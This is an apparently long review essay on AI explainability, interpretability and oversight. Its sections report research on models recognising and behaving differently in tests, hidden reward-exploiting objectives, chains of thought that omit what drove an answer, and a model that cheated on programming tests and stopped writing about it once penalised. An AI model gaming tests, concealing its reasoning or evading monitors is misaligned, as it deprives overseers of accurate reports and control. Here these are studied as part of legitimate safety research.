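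People could test parts of the plan in cages, then on a remote island, and simulate the rest. To judge whether the results would carry over to a continent, they would need to understand mosquitoes and the animals that eat them, but not how the system came up with the plan. If the plan came with an argument that ecologists could check step by step, they could judge it as they would a colleague's proposal. Without such an argument, or a way to stop partway, the system's good record on other problems would be a poor reason to go ahead.

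Acting on a system's advice is also harder to justify when people can't judge that advice. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that a doctor may use an opaque system if she can independently confirm its suggestion once she has seen it. It compares such a system to a spelling checker, which points out a mistake that the writer can then see for herself. This works well when confirming an answer is easier than finding it, but it doesn't help when the doctor can't tell whether the suggestion is right.

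*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) calls one result of this the reconciliation problem. A doctor who can't follow a system's reasoning has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. If both have track records, she does have something to go on. Suppose the system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, the doctor is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they will on average divide as follows:

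- both are right in 72
- only the system is right in 18
- only the doctor is right in 8
- both are wrong in 2

The doctor and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69%. A doctor who knows only the track records should therefore defer to the system every time. She would get 90 cases right instead of 80, but she would get 8 cases wrong that she would have got right on her own. A good explanation might let her recognise some of those 8, and researchers can measure whether explanations provide this benefit.

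*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) describes a system that warns doctors of low blood oxygen during operations and lists the factors behind each warning. With its help, the share of episodes that staff anticipated rose from 15% to 30%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the list of factors and how much from the warning itself.

The calculation about the doctor assumes that someone eventually finds out who was right. For advice about a country's education system over the next thirty years, nobody will find out in time, and nobody will see what the rejected policy would have done. Experts could rate the advice instead, but their ratings would measure how well it agrees with what they already believe. A system more accurate than the experts would then get low ratings where it was right and they were wrong, even though that advice is the reason to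 consult it.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Tests can be a poor guide to how a language model behaves elsewhere if the model can tell when someone is testing it, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so speeds measured there are a poor guide to speeds on other roads. This problem matters most for tests of whether a model will follow instructions and report honestly, because those tests are supposed to show how it will act when nobody is checking.

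Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported on an attempt to train models not to withhold or distort information that their users needed. In one model, o3, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that they behaved better when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary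 use. That same month, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test.

By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to limit what testers were willing to conclude. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a brief assessment of an early version of the model by Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further work. Counts of such mentions also miss any case in which a model recognises a test but doesn't say so in its written reasoning.

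Evaluation awareness weakens the statistical case for trusting a clean record, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them and behaves differently on those. Only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.3%. If testers run more tests of the same kind, only the ones the system fails to recognise will help, and testers may not know which those are. The record remains good evidence about a task such as reading a mammogram, where recognising a test doesn't help a system do better.

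#### Looking inside for a hidden objective

If a system's behaviour in tests can mislead, testers have more reason to examine how it works. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to have an objective that it would not admit to. During training, programs called reward models score a language model's answers, and these programs have flaws. The hidden objective was to give answers that the reward models would score highly, even when those answers were worse for the user.

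Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model and using a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which correspond to ideas people can recognise. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

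This is evidence that access to a model's internals can help auditors, but the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of interpretability. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents about the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. The teams also knew there was something to find. Auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't know that, so if they found nothing, they would have to decide whether they had missed something.

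In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that people could be sure a system is not deceptive. He used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to very reliable safeguards. The argument for it is that a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, and the tools that separate them make errors. Researchers could find evidence of deception, but to show that there is none, they would need to know that their search had missed nothing.

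A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that the best explanations so far covered only tiny parts of a model, and accounted for perhaps 20–50% of those parts. The understood part would also still have to be useful when run alone.

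Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing. He expects it to make safeguards more reliable as one of several layers of defence, and he is much more hopeful about using it on systems that fall short of superintelligence. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests can provide very high reliability, which he loosely defines as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, but he admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

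Several of the researchers who replied to Nanda work on *AI control*, which aims to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. One of them explained that this work usually assumes that neither inspecting nor questioning a system will reveal its intentions, and relies mostly on establishing what the system can't do. For example, if a program that recommends payments has no access to the bank account, a person can check each payment before making it. The program then can't make an unauthorised transfer, whether or not it detects that it is being tested, but the person can still approve a bad payment that looks like a good one.

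## Are the explanations that AI systems give true?

People who have to approve an AI system's payments or diagnoses often want a reason for each one. Programs can supply reasons as highlighted images, ranked lists of factors or paragraphs of text. Three things need checking: whether the system predicts accurately, whether the explanation is faithful to what the system computed, and whether the system works in the same way as the part of the world it predicts. Accurate predictions alone don't establish the other two, though they can make an explanation easier to believe.

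*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that accuracy and faithfulness together don't show that a system works as the world does. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on whenever exactly one switch is up. One program predicts whether the light is on by counting the raised switches and checking whether the count is odd. Another checks whether the switches are in different positions. Both are right for all four settings.

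A faithful explanation of the first program is that it counts switches, but the wiring in the wall doesn't count anything. Each switch connects to one of two wires, and current flows only when both switches connect to the same wire. Someone who knows this can work out that cutting one wire will leave the light working in only one of the two "on" settings. Knowing only how the program works isn't enough to work this out, even though the program is always right about the undamaged light.

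Oh and Jin also describe a real case, in which DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To check this, the researchers swapped a letter between a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the letters helped predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps had correctly shown what the networks used, but only someone who knew about X-rays could tell that the letters had nothing to do with the disease.

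Testing at more hospitals would not reveal a misleading feature that was the same everywhere. Suppose technicians always positioned sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relied on posture and one that relied on the lungs would then match each other's diagnosis for every patient. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, or an image altered to look that way. Without such a case, accuracy could not show that a network was using posture, but a faithful explanation could.

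The same gap exists for human theories, since Ptolemy's circles predicted the planets' positions without matching how they move. Oh and Jin accept that a system's good record can justify believing its predictions. They object only to treating an explanation of the system as an explanation of what causes the outcomes the system predicts. Developers could build known causes into a network, but the knowledge of those causes would come from the developers, not from the network's accuracy.

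The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can fail to understand the world through a model because they lack evidence connecting it to its subject, not because the model is opaque. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Whether the model explains real segregation depends on whether people choose homes this way, not on how someone programmed the simulation.

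Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, object that AlphaFold 2 has a great deal of evidence behind it but does not explain why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan's idea can still hold if people assess link uncertainty separately for each claim. For AlphaFold, it is low for claims about proteins' shapes, where its predictions have a record of being tested, and high for claims about how proteins fold.

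### How programs highlight what mattered

Many explanations of image models use *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes relative to a small change in each input. If a model's score is 3*a* + 0.5*b*, raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, so the gradient for *a* is 3. The gradient for *b* is 0.5.

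For a network that recognises birds, a program runs a photograph through the network and records the score for "bird". It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each layer's values would affect the score, until it has a number for every pixel. It displays the pixels with larger numbers more brightly, producing a type of heat map called a *saliency map*. The mathematicians who studied knots used the same idea to find the inputs that mattered.

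A gradient can miss an important input because it only measures the effect of small changes. Suppose a score equals *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. When *a* is 5, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though *a* is the only input. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient as the input rises from a baseline, here 0, to its actual value. The gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the total change of 5 gives 1, which is the whole score.

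Other methods are designed to produce clearer pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero at certain steps as it works backwards through the network. But *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed with two simple tests that a clear picture may reveal little about the network.

The first test replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until nothing the network had learned remained. An explanation that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone. Maps of plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combined it with GradCAM, did not change.

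The second test compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The network trained on shuffled labels could memorise its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for this network, as if it had learned to recognise the digit.

Maps from integrated gradients were misleading in another way. People could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, but the values behind the map, including whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer correlated with the originals. The method multiplies by the pixel values, so a map can look convincing just because the bird is in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a program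 that outlines objects without using a trained network.

Later work partly supports and partly disputes this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients do respond when the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can distort the comparison, and describes specially designed tasks on which guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. A method that fails the original test may therefore do better on a different task.

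Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. Changing the input and watching the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays, is more informative. Particle physicists have done something similar with training data. Boge and Mosig describe an experiment in which giving a network certain physical quantities directly hardly improved its performance, but removing all information about them from the data ruined it. The network had evidently been computing those quantities from the rest of the data, although the experiment did not show how.

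### Does a chain of thought give the real reasons?

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Many write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test its faithfulness, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

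In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. He had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach the answer. He also tried a combined method that accepted any chain containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

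| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the combined method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

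The sixth kind of hint put the target answer first in the list of choices, but this rarely changed a model's answer.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.7% of the chains faithful overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The combined method classified 82.6% as faithful. The gap between the two is largest for the professor hint, probably because a chain can mention the professor and then offer other reasons for the answer. The combined method would accept that chain, while a judge looking for reliance on the hint might not.

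Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. A percentage from this test therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Both studies still found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

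Users who see only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. In tests on three small language models, they replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the chain had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

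Given 16 attempts, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's data or in a visual marker.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the chain of thought false. But someone checking whether a model copied from a stolen answer key needs to know about the omitted hint. If they read only one attempt, it doesn't help that another might have mentioned the hint.

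*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation, and tries to predict its answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate, and the paper concludes that language models' explanations do. The test doesn't depend on spotting a particular hint. Help with prediction is closer to what people want from an explanation than a list of every influence, but an explanation that helps with similar questions may still mislead people about unusual ones.

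Results from small models may not apply to the most capable ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring the model's behaviour than those of earlier OpenAI models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remains readable and informative.

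Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish five kinds of information, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. Each kind had been reported by at least one developer, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left something out. These three companies also rely mostly on private tests that differ between companies, so outsiders can't compare their results or easily repeat them. The decline in monitorability is somewhat more believable because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little commercial reason to report it.

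A chain of thought that omits some of a model's reasoning can still help detect misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its own system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, if the system had been running. That estimate wouldn't apply to a future model that could plan a similar attack without writing the plan down.

### Do explanations help the people who read them?

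A faithful explanation can still be useless if people misunderstand it. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment in which people predicted how an AI system would classify images. Explanations helped them predict the system's mistakes, but helped less when the system was right. For 33 of the 89 images, the explanation made people's predictions worse, which developers would have missed if they had judged the explanations only by the average.

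Predicting a system's mistakes is also different from rejecting its bad advice. In the earlier example, where the doctor did best by always deferring to the system, she alone was right in 8 of 100 cases and the system alone was right in 18. If explanations lead her to overrule the system in 4 of those 8 cases, she gains only if they also lead her to overrule it in fewer than 4 of the 18. A study of such explanations therefore has to count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Asking whether people liked the explanation or trusted the system more would not measure either.

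Researchers who develop explanation methods often don't test them on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The group read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a test of the method on people.

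The true share of papers that test explanations with people is probably much higher than Suh and colleagues' figure. They did not check the other 18,001 papers, and their search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test with people. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that about one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Even at that rate, most methods would not have been tested with people.

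Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many used college students to test tools meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some researchers only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, which doesn't show whether they understood it.

### Turning an explanation into a test

Boge and Mosig are more hopeful that explanations of AI systems can help scientists understand the world. They argue that scientists should treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses, combine it with what they already know, and derive a prediction that a new experiment could prove wrong. The system can remain opaque because scientists only need to know which patterns in the data it used, not how it used them.

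The history of scurvy, a disease that once killed many sailors, illustrates the value of explanations. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured it. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Once chemists identified vitamin C as the active ingredient, they could explain these failures and manufacture the vitamin cheaply. Lind's trial justified giving sailors fresh lemons but did not show which changes would ruin the remedy.

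One of Boge and Mosig's AI examples is a network that identified tumours in images of tissue. A heat map suggested that the network was responding to cancerous cells, but it might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to show where the tumour was, and the result agreed with the map. This was a real test because the stain provided evidence that wasn't in the original image. As Boge and Mosig acknowledge, though, it explained the network's decision without revealing anything new about cancer.

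Their best case comes from drug research. Some molecules act on two proteins, which can be useful in a drug, and chemists want to know what makes them do so. In 2021 Feldmann and colleagues trained *random forests*, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, to tell these dual-target molecules from those that act on only one of the proteins. They then calculated *Shapley values* for the features of each molecule. This method compares the model's predictions with and without a feature, for different combinations of the other features, and averages the differences.

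For one pair of proteins, the most important features formed the structure of caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all the single-target molecules that contained caffeine, further evidence that they were relying on it. This suggested the chemical hypothesis that a caffeine structure causes the dual activity in some molecules. The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which other caffeine-based molecules had acted on both proteins.

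The evidence isn't strong enough to support Boge and Mosig's conclusion that caffeine's role is the only reasonable explanation left. The 2008 study was an independent check because it involved different molecules, but its results were already known. Chemists may also have made many molecules from caffeine because they expected them to act on these proteins, which would make caffeine common among the known dual-target molecules. And some molecules that contained caffeine acted on only one protein, so caffeine alone isn't enough to make a molecule act on both.

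Chemists can still test the hypothesis directly. Boge and Mosig suggest altering the caffeine structure in a molecule and measuring whether the molecule still acts on both proteins. If that is too difficult, chemists could compare a varied group of molecules that contain the caffeine structure with a similar group without it.

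## Does making a system explainable reduce its capability?

Developers can try to build a system that people can read from the start, instead of explaining an opaque one afterward. Many assume that the readable system will be worse at its task. Making a system readable could reduce the accuracy of its predictions, require more computing power, or take more of people's time. A readable system can be as accurate as an opaque one but need too much computing power to train, or it can need little computing power but take years to explain.

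### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy by grading two prediction methods. He gave one of them, the decision tree, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A decision tree uses a series of questions about a case, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Breiman had used one to study why criminal cases took so long in Colorado, and one of its questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. After he explained the tree to a group of Colorado judges, he heard one tell another that it confirmed a suspicion about District N.

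Breiman gave random forests, which combine the votes of perhaps 100 such trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because it is so hard to untangle the votes. He compared the two methods on ten sets of data, including these:

| What the method had to identify | Forest's error rate | Single tree's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
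| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He advised statisticians to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the predictions work.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker keeps the formula secret, and it may use more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search records from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules. The list predicted that these people would be arrested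 again within two years, and that nobody else would:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- people with more than three previous offences

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result in 2018 with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. COMPAS is secret but may not be complex or especially good, so beating it proves little by itself. But Dressel and Farid also tried a more complex method on the same records, and it did no better.

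Rudin's general argument starts from Breiman's observation that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. A statistician who wants a formula that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and many of them usually give almost the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He saw it as a reason to distrust readable models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get a very different decision tree with almost the same accuracy, and each tree gave a different picture of which variables mattered.

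Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the same effect to argue against the dilemma. If many different models predict about equally well, a simple one is often among them, and modern computers can search for it. She thinks Breiman found simple models inaccurate because he was considering linear formulas and unoptimised decision trees.

This argument works best when outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a simple model disagrees with the best possible model on 10% of yes-or-no cases. If even the best model is right in only 55% of those cases, the simple one is right in the other 45%, and its overall accuracy is lower by

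0.10 × (55% − 45%) = 1 percentage point.

If the best model is right in 99% of the disputed cases, the simple one is 9.8 percentage points less accurate overall. New arrests and diabetes are hard to predict from the available facts, so many models do about equally well. Letters are different, because a careful reader can identify nearly all of them. Breiman's results mostly fit this pattern, although the single tree also did much worse than the forest on the glass data, where even the forest made many errors.

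Rudin's claim holds up well for *tabular data*, data in rows and columns such as medical records. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven standard methods with seven readable ones on 20 tabular datasets. Across 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The readable models give each input its own curve and add up the results, so a doctor can see how the predicted risk changes with age. Caruana and colleagues trained a model of the same type on pneumonia records, and it ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest did.

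Opaque methods are also improving, so such comparisons need repeating. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. In their tests, it beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

Rudin has also proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this rule and predicts that opaque models would rarely, if ever, qualify. But the standard of proof seems too strict. A developer who searches for an interpretable model and fails to find one hasn't proved that none exists, and patients could go without a better system in the meantime. It would be more practical to require developers to build the best interpretable model they can and report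 how much less accurate it is than the opaque one.

### When a short explanation has to be wrong

Some rules have no good simple model. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts can be written as a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. If the answer is yes exactly when the third fact is true, one sentence can replace the table. But if someone filled in the table by flipping a coin for each entry, there would generally be no shorter way to state the rule.

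This follows from counting. Each entry takes one bit, so the table takes 1,048,576 bits. A description of a table is also a string of bits, and each description can specify only one table. There are far fewer short descriptions than tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the table itself.

A short explanation of a coin-flip table can't even be roughly right. An explanation of about 200 words takes some 10,000 bits. Any particular explanation will agree with the table on about half the entries, and the chance that it agrees on 55.8% or more is below

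e^(−2 × 0.058² × 1,048,576) ≈ e^(−7,055).

There are only about e^6,932 possible explanations of 200 words or fewer, so for practically every table, even the best one would be right on less than 56% of entries, compared with 50% for guessing.

The argument assumes that nature's rules are as irregular as coin flips. If they were, no system could learn them from examples either, because the entries it had seen would not help it predict the rest. A network's success in predicting new cases is evidence of some regularity.

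A regularity that a network can learn may still be too complicated for a person to understand. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, which take up far less space than the 200 million structures people have predicted with it. The weights are therefore a much shorter description than a list of the structures, but a person can't grasp 93 million numbers as an explanation. No one knows whether a version short enough for a person to understand exists.

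Many subjects combine simple rules with long lists of exceptions. English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", except for around 200 irregular verbs that include the most common ones, such as "be", "have" and "go". Someone who knew only the rule would make mistakes in almost every conversation. Adding a full list of exceptions would fix this, and the explanation would take longer to write and learn but would still be clear, because each entry is easy to read. Much of what a language model has learned may be like this, in which case explaining it accurately would mainly take time.

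### What a readable language model costs

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how making a small language model readable affects its capability. A *neuron* is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number. In ordinary networks, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to perform many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. Gao's team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

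The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched each model for the smallest set of components, called a *circuit*, that could do the task with all other components held at their average values. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.

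The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. In an early layer, it calculates two numbers for each symbol in the code. The first indicates whether the symbol is a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the network, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second. The model then produces the matching mark.

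Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model supply one bracket where two were needed. The model made that mistake when they tested it, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let them predict the failure, whereas researchers discovered the weakness of KataGo, a Go program, only by training another program to attack it.

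The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and needed about a day of work to explain each one. Even so, they only partly understood the third, which tracks the type of a variable. In more complex circuits, a concept is often still spread over several components that also do other jobs.

Removing more of the weights in a model of a given size makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of remaining weights is both easier to read and more accurate, so developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by using more computing power. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability.

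Engineers could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones or as capable as the best systems. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More capable models might do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

A less compute-intensive use of sparse models may be to study ordinary ones. The group trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with translators that convert internal activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which made it much more likely to choose a single mark instead of a double one. The method worked less well on another task. In later work on sparse models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear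 Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

### Training a model to show its work

People can sometimes check an answer without understanding the network, provided the model writes out its reasoning clearly. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them only for correct answers and not for clarity. People with limited time to check the solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

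The group then trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Sometimes the larger model had to write a correct solution that would convince the verifier, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. The verifier learned to tell them apart, so the larger model had to make its correct solutions easier to check. People also became better at checking them. But the model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, and the researchers called the difference a "legibility tax". These models were far weaker than today's, and people could already solve the problems used, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose now.

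Training a model to write acceptable reasoning can also backfire. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A second language model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the first model's actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

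Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to train chains of thought directly to look good, even if doing so would improve the model. They called the lost improvement a "monitorability tax". *Monitorability* is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can predict or detect its behaviour. It is a more limited goal than complete faithfulness.

Developers can also make models easier to monitor by using more computing power. OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it took more computing power to run. The paper also found that training that rewards correct answers had not yet made models much harder to monitor.

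GPT-6 Astra seems to be a worse case. OpenAI reported that its reasoning is much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, and that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A model that can solve a problem this way has less need to write out its plans where people can read them. Making it write more would use more computing power and might not reveal how it reached the answer. This is evidence that capability and monitorability can conflict. But Astra differs from earlier models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that greater capability caused the decline, or how much capability Astra would have lost if OpenAI had kept its reasoning as easy to monitor as before.

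### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Developers have less reason to change how they build neural networks if people can already read ordinary ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that people mostly can. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI systems, and calls his claim a working hypothesis.

Cammarata challenges a theory called *superposition*, which he helped develop. According to this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, and researchers have to untangle them before they can understand the network. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition program, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models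 may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

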